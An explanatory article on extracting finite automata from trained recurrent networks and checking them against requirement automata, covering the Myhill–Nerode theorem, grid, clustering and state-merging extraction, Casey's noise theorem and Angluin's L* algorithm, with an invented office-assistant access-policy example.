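# Extracting automata from trained neural networks as checkable descriptions of behaviour

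## What is an extracted automaton, and what can be checked with it?

An extracted automaton is a small state machine that describes how a trained neural network responds to sequences of symbols. It is a list of states and a table of moves between them, so a program can examine every part of it, which nobody can do directly with a network that reads sequences of any length. Engineers have long used finite automata to verify hardware and software. They have also inferred automata from systems too complicated to analyse from the inside, such as smartcards and implementations of the network protocols TCP and SSH (Fica and Otop, 2025, *Active Automata Learning with Advice*). Researchers began to do the same with neural networks in the 1990s. More recently, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive automata that handle probabilities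 from transformers, the design behind most of today's language models.

A network is hard to check directly. A checker that can only feed sequences to the network and look at the answers must, in the worst case, try every sequence up to the chosen length, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. With only four symbols, there are about 1.5 trillion sequences of length 20 or less, and the number roughly quadruples each time the maximum length grows by one. Looking inside the network does not remove the difficulty in general. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes the result that the "emptiness problem" is undecidable for recurrent networks: no algorithm can take an arbitrary recurrent network, idealised so that it computes with exact numbers, and always determine correctly whether it accepts any sequence at all. For a finite automaton, this question is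 easy to answer by checking whether the machine can reach an accepting state.

### Strings, languages and finite automata

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, usually written Σ. A *string* is a finite, possibly empty sequence of symbols from Σ, and a *language* is any set of strings.

In an invented example, an office assistant program can take four kinds of action: read a private file (r), get approval (a), send a message (s), or do something neutral (n). So Σ = {r, a, s, n}, and a log of the program's actions is a string such as r n a s. A trained network accepts or rejects each log, and the logs it accepts make up the network's language.

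A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, has five parts: a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a starting state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The machine starts in q₀ and reads a string one symbol at a time, moving each time to the state δ gives. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state in F. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) set out this yes-or-no form, which is still standard.

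Suppose that someone has extracted the following DFA from the network in the example. How they did it does not matter yet.

| Extracted automaton | r | a | s | n | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | read | approved | start | start | accept |
| read | read | approved | reject | read | accept |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | approved | accept |
| reject | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |

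On the log *r n s*, the machine goes from *start* to *read*, stays in *read*, and then moves to *reject*. On *r a s*, it goes to *read*, then to *approved*, and stays there, so it accepts. The sixteen entries determine whether the machine accepts a log of any length. They also contain a fault, because the machine can never leave *approved*, so a single approval is permanent.

### A state is a class of histories

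The language an automaton accepts determines which states it needs, by a theorem usually named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Two strings x and y are equivalent for a language L if, for every string z, xz belongs to L exactly when yz does. This means that whatever comes next, the verdict will be the same for both. In the example, the logs a, r a and a n s are all equivalent. The empty log and the log r are not equivalent, because adding an s gives an accepted log in the first case and a rejected one in the second.

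By the first part of the theorem, some DFA accepts exactly L if and only if the equivalence relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. By the second, a corollary that Rabin and Scott credit to Nerode, the number of classes is the smallest number of states that any DFA for L can have. The DFA of that size is the *minimal DFA*. Its states are the classes, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. If x and y have the same futures, so do xr and yr. The class reached by adding r is therefore well defined, which is why the construction works.

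The extracted automaton above is minimal. The empty string separates reject from the other three states, and s separates read from start and from approved. Every single action from either start or approved leads to acceptance, so only the two-step continuation r s separates them, ending in reject from start and in acceptance from approved.

Such gaps can be much longer. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on one and illegal on the other has length 4, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of length 29 are legal on both. With columns that hold 1,000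 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random still picks a legal next move in more than 99% of states. Extracting an automaton by comparing only next symbols has the same problem. In the office example, this method would merge start with approved, and the extracted automaton could then fail to show the network's fault.

The theorem also shows that some languages have no DFA. Rabin and Scott consider the strings that have some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s again. Adding 100 to 00 gives a string in this language, but adding it to 000 does not, so each number of opening 0s needs its own class. There are infinitely many classes, so no DFA accepts exactly this language. If a network had learned it perfectly, any DFA extracted from the network would misclassify at least one string. A pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite machine, can recognise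 such patterns.

### A recurrent network as a state machine

A *recurrent neural network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, define such a network, when it gives yes-or-no verdicts, by four items: the number k of coordinates in the vector, a starting vector h₀, a function f that takes the current vector and the next symbol to a new vector, and a function g that maps each vector to accept or reject. To classify the log r a s, the network computes

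h₁ = f(h₀, r), h₂ = f(h₁, a), h₃ = f(h₂, s),

and g(h₃) is the verdict.

This is the definition of a DFA with one change: the set of all vectors of k real numbers has replaced the finite set Q. A network of this kind is therefore already a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, observe. (On an actual computer each coordinate takes up finitely many bits, so the number of states is strictly speaking finite. But 100 coordinates of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ vectors, and no search will get through those.)

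The vector summarizes all the input so far, usually with more distinctions than are necessary to determine the verdicts. For example, the network will typically hold different vectors after the logs `a n` and `a n n`, even if any given continuation would lead to the same verdict for both. Extraction means finding which differences between vectors affect some future verdict. One family of methods does this with a *state abstraction*, a rule that assigns each vector to one of finitely many states. Another uses only the verdicts. For networks that output probabilities, such as language models, the natural counterpart is a weighted automaton, which assigns each string a number instead of a yes or no.

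### What the network does and what it should do

Bollig describes formal verification as using an algorithm to check whether a mathematical model of a system is compatible with a mathematical statement of the requirement. With extraction, both the model and the requirement are automata, so they are easy to confuse.

The *extracted automaton* describes what the network does, and it can be wrong by failing to match the network. People write the *requirement automaton* to specify which sequences they permit. If it is wrong, they have specified the wrong requirement, and studying the network will not reveal the mistake.

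The office assistant's rule is that after reading a private file, it may not send anything until it gets approval. Each new read requires a new approval.

| Requirement automaton | r | a | s | n | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | holding | clean | clean | clean | permitted |
| holding | holding | clean | bad | holding | permitted |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | forbidden |

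This automaton derives from one in *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) that has two states and forbids any send operation after a file read. Schneider intended it for a different use, a mechanism that watches a program as it runs and stops it just before a forbidden step, but the same automaton can serve both purposes.

A requirement need not describe the whole task. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that should recognise valid XML, a text format built from nested opening and closing tags. No DFA captures valid XML exactly, but given a fixed list of tags, a DFA can express the weaker requirement that every opening tag has a corresponding closing tag somewhere after it. One can then check whether everything the network R accepts meets this requirement A, written L(R) ⊆ L(A), without expecting the two languages to be equal.

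Some policies cannot be expressed as a verdict on one log at a time. Schneider explains that whether information leaks from a secret file into a message depends on what the message would have contained in other possible runs. The rule in the table is a cruder substitute that restricts only the order of actions, not the content of the messages.

### Running the two machines in parallel

Comparing the automata means running both on the same string and tracking the pair of states they are in. The search begins at (start, clean). The symbol r takes start to read and clean to holding, so the pair becomes (read, holding). A violation is a reachable pair in which the extracted automaton accepts the string and the requirement forbids it.

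The pair after a string w consists of exactly the two states that the machines would reach on w separately. So if some string is accepted by one machine and forbidden by the other, it leads to a violating pair, and every reachable violating pair comes from such a string. Esparza and Blondin (2023), in *Automata Theory*, a textbook, prove this and give an algorithm that builds pairs only as it reaches them and stops at the first violation. Any order of search gives the right answer. Breadth-first order, which handles all pairs one step away before those two steps away, also guarantees that the first violation found is a shortest one. Here is the whole search for the office assistant:

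| Order | Pair | Shortest string that reaches it | New pairs found from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start, clean) | empty | (read, holding) on r; (approved, clean) on a |
| 2 | (read, holding) | r | (reject, bad) on s |
| 3 | (approved, clean) | a | (approved, holding) on r |
| 4 | (reject, bad) | r s | none |
| 5 | (approved, holding) | a r | (approved, bad) on s |
| 6 | (approved, bad) | a r s | violation |

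The fourth pair is harmless because both machines reject there. The sixth is the fault, because the extracted automaton accepts a log in which the program gets approval before it has read anything, then reads a private file and sends a message. No shorter accepted log violates the rule, since the only way into (approved, bad) is an s from (approved, holding), and reaching that pair takes at least two steps, a then r.

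Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If every log in the test set has only one read, and any approval comes after it, the extracted automaton and the requirement agree on all of them. Esparza and Blondin give a similar example of an automaton that is supposed to accept all multiples of 3 in binary. It accepts every multiple from 0 to 27, but the parallel search returns 11110 (30), which it wrongly rejects.

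The search takes little computation. There are at most |Q₁| · |Q₂| pairs, where |Q₁| and |Q₂| are the machines' state counts, and each pair needs one look-up per symbol in each table. In the example, that is at most 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 joint moves. Rabin and Scott had already shown that such questions can be settled in a finite number of steps, by proving that if an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states. Applied to the twelve possible pairs, their result would permit a brute-force check of all logs of up to eleven actions, of which there are about 5.6 million. Searching the pairs avoids nearly all of that work. It can still be slow when both machines are large, because for some automata every pair is reachable.

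The pairs can also be used to turn one violation into many. The symbols a, s and n leave (approved, clean) unchanged, and r and n leave (approved, holding) unchanged, so inserting any number of them at those points in a r s still gives a violation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used loops of this kind to diagnose networks that they had trained on randomly generated automata. In one case the search produced a five-symbol violation whose first four symbols formed a loop in the extracted automaton. They repeated the loop between 1 and 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They counted a violation as extending to a family if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions were also violations, and 81 of the 109 violations found in these experiments met this criterion.

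The same six pairs also prove that the extracted automaton never makes the opposite error of rejecting a log that the rule permits, however long the log is. Such an error would require a reachable pair that combines reject with clean or holding, and none of the six does. The list of reachable pairs is complete because (approved, bad) leads only back to itself.

### From the automaton back to the network

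However, this proof applies only to the extracted automaton. The violation a r s can easily be checked on the network itself by running it on those three symbols. If the network accepts the sequence, the violation is real, however poor the extraction was. If the network rejects it, the violation is "spurious", in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' term, and the automaton needs correcting.

A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret, because the network might accept a forbidden log that the extracted automaton rejects, and the search would miss it. Ruling this out requires knowing that the automaton accepts everything the network accepts, which extraction methods do not generally establish. Weiss and colleagues build two finite descriptions of a network and refine them until they agree, but note that even then neither is guaranteed to match the network. The parallel check is exact for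 the automaton, but its result may not carry over to the network.

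## How is an automaton read from a network's internal states?

The oldest extraction methods use a state abstraction to sort the network's internal vectors into states, then record which state follows which on each symbol. Ideally, two vectors share a state only if the network would give the same outputs from both for every possible continuation of the input. Nobody can test every continuation, so these methods instead group vectors that lie near each other.

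### Cutting the space into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the vectors of a trained network tend to gather in clumps, and supposed that these clumps correspond to the states of a DFA. In their networks each of N neurons outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a vector is a point in an N-dimensional cube. Their method has four steps:

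1. Cut each dimension into q equal intervals, which divides the cube into qᴺ cells.
2. Make the cell of the network's initial vector the starting state. Feed in each symbol and note the cell where the new vector falls. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new state, which accepts if a designated output neuron is above 0.5. For a cell reached before, record only the move.
3. Continue breadth-first from each new state, always using the first vector that arrived in its cell. Stop when every state has a move for every symbol.
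4. Minimise the result by merging states that have the same futures.

In the worked example, a network with two neurons has learned to accept strings without three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. Minimisation reduces these six to four states. Three are for accepted strings that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is for strings that already contain three 0s in a row.

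Step 3 introduces the approximation. Many vectors can share a cell, and the next symbol may send them to different cells, but the automaton records only the transition of the first vector to reach the cell. The extracted automaton also depends on q. Omlin and Giles try q = 2, 3 and so on, and keep the first automaton that classifies the whole training set correctly. In all their experiments, this was also the smallest automaton that did so.

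They tested the method on a language defined by a random DFA with ten states. For the 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings, the average error rates against that DFA were as follows:

| Test strings | Network | Smallest automaton consistent with the training set | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
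| 1,000 of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The extracted automaton misclassified only 0.02% of long strings, while the network misclassified 4.59%. This suited Omlin and Giles, who wanted the grammar behind the data, but it is a problem for someone who wants to check the network. The two must have disagreed on at least 4.57% of these strings, so the automaton's fidelity to the network was at most about 95%, and the behaviour it failed to reproduce was mostly the network's mistakes.

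The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even with q = 2, the coarsest grid that divides anything, eight dimensions give 256 cells and 50 give 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 quadrillion. The search visits only the cells it can reach, but there may still be far too many. Weiss and colleagues tried q = 2 on gated recurrent units, a more recent type of recurrent network, with 50 to 500 dimensions. Each network had learned a language whose minimal DFA has five states. No extraction finished within the 50-second limit. With 50 dimensions and three symbols, the unfinished automata already had about 4,500 states. With 500 dimensions and five symbols, they had only about 700, because each step took longer to compute.

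A grid that is too coarse puts strings into the same state even when the network treats their continuations differently. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that no method is known for choosing the resolution, so people run the algorithm with several values and compare the results.

### Clusters instead of cells

One improvement is to draw the regions around the vectors that actually occur. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) describes the usual procedure: run the network on many strings, collect its vector after every symbol, group the vectors with a clustering algorithm, build the moves between groups, and minimise the resulting automaton. A common choice is k-means, which places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, shifts each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the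 last two steps until the groups settle. This gives k regions, however many dimensions the network has.

The weakness of clustering is that it requires choosing k, the number of clusters, in advance, even though extraction is supposed to discover the number of states. If k is too small, at least one cluster must contain strings that belong in different states. A larger k is safer because minimisation can merge duplicate states afterwards. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used k = 20 as a baseline on languages that need only a handful of states, and found that the results were not particularly sensitive to k.

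Vectors in the same cluster can also conflict. They may move to different clusters on the same symbol, and some may accept while others reject. The baseline resolves both kinds of conflict by majority vote, so the automaton omits the minority's behaviour. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which extracts automata that write an output string as they read, also starts from the most common move, but then resolves the conflicts with a state-splitting algorithm.

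### Merging states in a tree of examples

Merrill and Tsilivis's method does not require choosing a number of states. It begins with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each prefix of the strings in a sample. Each state is assigned the network's accept-or-reject decision and a vector from the network. The tree is correct on the sample but useless for other strings because it has no loops.

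The method then merges two states if both accept or both reject and their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the vectors must exceed 1 − κ, where κ is a small number the user chooses. The merged state keeps the moves of both. Suppose the tree in the office example contains the logs a and a n, and the network's vectors for them are nearly identical. Merging their states turns the n move between them into a loop, so the automaton also covers a n n, a n n n and so on, which were never in the sample. Requiring the same verdict does little to prevent wrong merges here, because the states *start* and *approved* both accept, and only the difference between their vectors would stop the method from merging them.

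Merrill and Tsilivis tested this on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two symbols, a standard benchmark since 1982. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 dimensions until the networks perfectly classified strings longer than the training strings, then built each tree from 300 strings of length 10. With κ = 0.01, the method found the correct DFA for languages 1 to 6 every time. Strings in language 7 have a block of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty. For this language, accuracy averaged 99.62% and the automaton was exactly right in three of five trials. The k-means baseline also recovered languages 1 to 6, but scored 57% on language 7, roughly chance. A shortage of clusters was probably not the cause, since the baseline had 20 and the language needs only five states, including a rejecting one.

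These networks made no errors, so an automaton that matched the language also matched the network. The experiment therefore could not reveal the problem in Omlin and Giles's results, where the automaton matched the language but not the network.

The threshold κ has taken over the role of q and k. On language 2, κ = 0.5 merged so much that the automaton accepted only the empty string, while κ = 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Merrill and Tsilivis also prove a condition under which merging is safe. It concerns *saturated* networks, in which every coordinate is at one of its two extremes, so that the vector sits at a corner of the cube. If two vectors, scaled to length 1, each lie within ε of their corner, and

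√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε),

where d is the number of dimensions, then the two have the same corner. With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, this requires ε to be below about 0.029. They did not measure whether their networks were that close, since a small κ worked anyway. And the guarantee is about the saturated version of the network, which can differ from the trained one.

A later variant, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), also merges states as long as some pair has a dissimilarity score below a chosen threshold. It gives the highest possible score to any pair in which only one state accepts.

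### Training past convergence

The networks in Merrill and Tsilivis's experiments reached 100% accuracy on the test strings within one or two passes through the training data, but further training made extraction easier. For language 6, which compares the numbers of a's and b's modulo 3, extracting a correct automaton took far fewer sample strings from a network trained for 20 passes than from one trained for two. For languages 1 to 6, the automaton before minimisation tended to shrink as training went on, though it sometimes grew suddenly. Further training seemed to bring together vectors that had been separated unnecessarily.

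*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the network's internal vector after each possible sequence as a separate state, which gives an infinite tree. When vectors for different sequences coincide, branches join. If enough of them coincide, every move leads to a state that already exists, and the machine is finite. On this view, training itself causes some of this merging. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that this happens because the weights grow, which pushes the network towards saturation. Manolios and Fanelli had already reported in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994) that networks can become true finite automata with long enough training.

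### From state machine to program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracts a state machine and then turns it into code. Its system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes, and looks for structure in the hidden-state vectors. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 vectors fell into four tight clusters, which encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. For other tasks the vectors lay on a stretched lattice, and MIPS read each point as a tuple of integers. Once every vector has a discrete label, look-up tables can describe the network. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables and writes them as a Python program.

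MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving meant producing a program with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so between them they solved 43. The 62 tasks include only those that the networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of about half applies only to extraction from such networks. They were also small, the largest having 81 dimensions.

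The number of states alone does not explain the failures. Keeping a running total modulo m takes only m states, yet MIPS succeeded for m = 3 and failed for every m from 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure across the benchmark. In some networks, noise and curvature distorted the lattice, so a few entries in the look-up table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Other networks, such as those trained to report the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities and had no clean set of discrete states to find.

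A proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, shows that the program extracted for binary addition correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the program but not the network, and we can only infer from tests that the network does the same on every input.

### Kolen's objection

These methods return a finite automaton whether or not the network behaves like one. A grid has finitely many cells, and the search records exactly one transition for each cell and symbol, so the result is always a DFA. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that such automata can be illusory.

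One problem with dividing a network's state space into cells is sensitivity to initial conditions. Kolen built a network with three state units and started it from 1,000 vectors within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, some of them gave output A and others output B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region occupied by the network's vectors. In a network like this, however small the cells are, some will contain vectors that eventually diverge, so a cell does not correspond to a state in the sense automata theory requires.

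Kolen's other reason is that the choice of partition can determine what kind of machine the observer finds. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and records at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Taken over all speeds, these patterns form a language that needs a pushdown automaton. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, the patterns have three runs of nearly equal length, and no pushdown automaton can recognise the language they form.

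The wheel example is a weaker objection when the network gives only yes-or-no answers, because the alphabet and the accepting threshold are fixed. The set of accepted strings then does not depend on the observer, even if the description of the internal states does. The objection about sensitivity is harder to answer. Kolen grants that neither objection matters to an engineer who wants a good automaton and will discard the network, but that reasoning does not apply to someone who plans to keep using the network.

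### What Casey's theorem assumes

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that for one class of networks the automaton really is there. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the setting, in which the theorem assumes that:

- the network has finitely many dimensions and recognises a regular language, with no limit on the length of the strings;
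- its vector is subject to noise, so that after each symbol it may be off by any amount smaller than some fixed ε > 0;
- the verdict is still correct for every sequence of vectors that such errors could produce;
- the vectors that count as accepting and those that count as rejecting form separate closed sets, which means that each set includes its own boundary.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on recurrent networks as state machines, explains that under these assumptions the network's state space must contain separate closed regions, one for each state of the DFA. Each region has a nonempty interior, so it cannot consist only of isolated points or a thin sheet. Starting from any vector in a region, the network accepts and rejects the same strings as the DFA does from the corresponding state.

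Casey also showed that the grid method works for such networks if the grid is fine enough. When the automaton enters a cell, it continues from the first vector that arrived there, not from the vector the network would have. If every cell is less than ε across, each substitution introduces an error smaller than ε. The automaton's whole run is then one of the noisy sequences that, by assumption, end in the correct verdict, so the automaton is right on every string.

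The required grid can be enormous, though. A cell with sides of length 1/q in N dimensions has a diagonal of √N/q, so this argument only works if q > √N/ε. With 50 dimensions and ε = 0.01, q must be at least 708, which gives more than 10¹⁴² cells. A coarser grid may well work, but the theorem does not specify one.

A companion result removes the need to assume that the language is regular. When the network reaches a vector after some string, noise could instead have produced any other vector within ε of it, so all of these vectors must lead to the same future verdicts. Each class of strings with the same future verdicts therefore occupies a ball of radius ε that no other class can enter. A bounded space has room for only finitely many such balls, so there are finitely many classes and, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the language is regular. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks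 Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired a technical error in the original proof. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen) also proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog computation to the power of finite automata.

The noise must be bounded. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit, so over a long string it will eventually push the vector into the wrong region. Maass and Sontag proved in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that recurrent networks with this kind of noise cannot recognise many regular languages. Casey was considering the round-off errors of a digital computer, which are bounded.

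### Which networks meet the assumptions?

Kolen's chaotic network does not contradict the theorem, because it fails the noise condition. The theorem does not establish whether training produces networks that meet this condition. Omlin and Giles found that their networks made more errors on long strings than on short ones, and attributed this to growing instability in the internal states. So those networks did not robustly recognise the language they had been trained on.

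*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) tests individual networks by extracting automata on a 200 × 200 grid and again on a 500 × 500 grid. The networks had two state neurons and were trained on Tomita's original, small sets of examples. If a network implements a finite automaton, the size of the extracted automaton should level off as the grid becomes finer. For the network trained on language 6, the extracted automaton grew from 7,123 states to 39,200, but after more training the same network gave three states on both grids. In a single pass through the data, the weights of the network trained on language 4 moved by a distance of 0.004, and its largest extracted automaton fell from 2,564 states to four.

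Longer training did not always have this effect. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 had learned all their examples, but still appeared to accept non-regular languages after 10,000 passes. Merrill and Tsilivis trained much larger networks on 100,000 strings per language, and the amount of data may explain why their results were much cleaner. A few dozen examples are compatible with many languages, and a non-regular one may be easier for a small network to fit.

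Blair and Pollack also prove a condition under which an extracted automaton is exact. Their method starts with two regions, the accepting and the rejecting vectors. Wherever a symbol takes vectors from the same region into different regions, the method splits that region by where its vectors go, then repeats. If the splitting ever stops, so that each symbol takes all of a region's vectors into a single region, the automaton accepts exactly the strings the network accepts. For the network trained on language 4, it stopped after three rounds. However, they had to split a grid of points instead of the full continuous space, so they describe their results as strong empirical evidence, not formal proof. They don't claim the method is efficient beyond a few dimensions.

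## How can an automaton be learned by questioning the network?

State abstraction involves guessing which of a network's internal vectors belong together. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, doesn't need the vectors. It learns a DFA by asking two kinds of question of a "teacher", which can be anything that can answer them. A *membership query* is a request for the verdict on one string. An *equivalence query* is a request to check whether a proposed DFA gives the right verdict on every string. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, a string that the DFA gets wrong. Weiss and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use a trained network as the teacher.

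### A worked table

L* records the network's verdicts in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry is 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 if it rejects it. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as one state, because no suffix tried so far distinguishes them.

Suppose that the target consists of all strings over a and b in which the number of a's is divisible by three. L* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. Zero is divisible by three, so the entry is 1. To see where each symbol leads, L* also looks up a, which gives 0, and b, which gives 1. No state has the row 0 yet, so a becomes the second state, and L* looks up its two continuations:

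| Prefix | Role | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| empty | state | 1 |
| a | state | 0 |
| b | continuation | 1 |
| aa | continuation | 0 |
| ab | continuation | 0 |

Every continuation now has the same row as some state, so the table is "closed" and defines a DFA. The symbol a leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one, and every other transition stays in the same state. This DFA accepts only the strings that contain no a. The equivalence query fails, and the shortest counterexample is aaa.

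L* then locates the mistake. It swaps the beginning of the counterexample for the prefix that represents the state the DFA has reached by that point, and looks up the verdict on the result. After aa, the DFA is in the state that a represents. Swapping aa for a turns aaa into aa, and the verdict changes from 1 to 0. So a and aa belong in different states, and the rest of the counterexample, the suffix a, separates them. It becomes a new column:

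| Prefix | Role | Empty suffix | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | state | 1 | 0 |
| a | state | 0 | 0 |
| aa | state | 0 | 1 |
| b | continuation | 1 | 0 |
| ab | continuation | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | continuation | 1 | 0 |
| aab | continuation | 0 | 1 |

With the new column, the row for aa no longer matched either existing state, so L* made it a third state and looked up aaa and aab. In the resulting automaton, the symbol a cycled through the three states and b left each state unchanged. This automaton passed the second equivalence query. The whole run needed verdicts on 11 different strings.

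The version of L* in Weiss and colleagues' appendix adds one suffix per counterexample. Angluin's original adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows. In the example, a and aa would then both be states with the row 0, although appending an a gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. L* repairs this "inconsistency" by adding the same suffix, a, so the DFA is the same, but the table needs 14 strings.

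### Why the equivalence query matters

Every counterexample leads to at least one new state. Two prefixes in the same Myhill–Nerode class always have the same row, so the number of states can't exceed n, the number in the minimal DFA for the target. L* therefore makes at most n equivalence queries. In an extended version of their paper from 2022, Weiss and colleagues state that L* returns the minimal DFA for any regular language in time polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. When each counterexample adds one suffix, the table needs at most n(n|Σ| + 1) different strings. The office assistant's automaton has four states and four actions, so its limit is 68 strings.

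This guarantee requires every answer to be correct, and the office assistant example shows what one wrong answer can do. Suppose the assistant's network behaves exactly like the four-state automaton, including the fault that a single approval is permanent. The network accepts every log of one action, so L* first proposes a DFA that accepts everything. The counterexample r s adds the suffix s, and L* then proposes a three-state DFA identical to the requirement automaton, which requires a new approval after every read.

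If the equivalence query wrongly succeeded at this point, the learner would return a three-state DFA that is the same as the requirement. A search for violations would then find none, even though the network accepts a r s. The network and the DFA agree on every log of one or two actions, and a r s is the only one of the 64 three-action logs on which they differ. Random testing would still find the mistake soon, because they differ on about three-quarters of long random logs.

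### A network in the teacher's place

Running the network on a string answers a membership query. No algorithm can answer equivalence queries for every idealised recurrent network, because it could then decide whether a network accepts any string at all by comparing it with a DFA that rejects every string. This is the emptiness problem, which is undecidable for these networks.

Weiss and colleagues compare the DFA that L* proposes, its *hypothesis*, with a second description of the network, a state abstraction. They build the abstraction as Omlin and Giles do, so the first vector that enters a region determines where the region's moves lead, but they start with a single region that contains every vector and divide it only where the comparison shows that they must. When the hypothesis and the abstraction classify a string differently, at least one is wrong about the network, and running the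 network on that string shows which.

The comparison explores both machines in parallel. For each region it reaches, it notes which state the hypothesis is in after the same string. If the two machines are equivalent, every region corresponds to exactly one state, because the hypothesis is minimal. Several regions may share a state, since the abstraction need not be minimal. The search looks for two kinds of conflict:

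- The network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a string that the search has just followed. This string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
- Two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some suffix s separates these states, so the method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, L* receives that string as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats w₁ and w₂ differently, so they should not share a region. The method splits the region and starts the comparison again.

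To split a region, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. The boundary can be curved. Each split adds one region, however many dimensions the vectors have. When several counterexamples are available, the method gives L* the shortest, because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalise well.

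Suppose a network has learned the divisible-by-three language perfectly, and the search compares it with the two-state hypothesis from the first table. At the start there is only one region, so the empty string and a share it, but they lead to different states of the hypothesis. The network accepts the empty string and rejects a, as the hypothesis predicts, so the region splits. If the vector for aa then falls in a region of its own, the search continues to aaa, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, and L* gets the counterexample it needs. But if the vector falls in the same region as a, the search stops there, because it has already visited that region and paired it with the expected state. The method then accepts the wrong two-state automaton.

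### Real states, uncertain mergers

Any two states of the extracted automaton have different rows, which means that the network, when queried, accepted some suffix after one state's prefix and rejected it after the other's. A DFA that reproduces the network's verdicts must keep those prefixes in separate states, so it needs at least as many states as the extracted automaton. Grids and clusters offer no such guarantee, because a badly placed boundary can create distinctions that the network does not make, and these may survive minimisation.

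The evidence for merging states is weaker. In the two-state hypothesis, a and aa led to the same state only because no column had yet separated them. L* can produce an automaton with too few states, but never one with too many.

The abstraction is meant to catch this error, but it can make the same one because it follows only one vector out of each region, and early in the extraction both descriptions reflect only very short strings. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues made the first split much finer than the later ones. It divides the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which allows up to 1,024 regions. They also test extra strings before accepting a hypothesis. In 2018 they used one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and in the extended version they usually used 100 random strings.

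The extended version includes a test of the method without these safeguards. One group consisted of ten LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, another common recurrent design) with 500 dimensions per layer, which had learned languages whose minimal DFAs have ten states. With the safeguards, the extracted automata had ten states on average and agreed with the networks on all the test strings. Without them, the method accepted L*'s first hypothesis every time, and the automata had 1.7 states on average and agreed with the networks on only about 55% of strings, which is close to chance.

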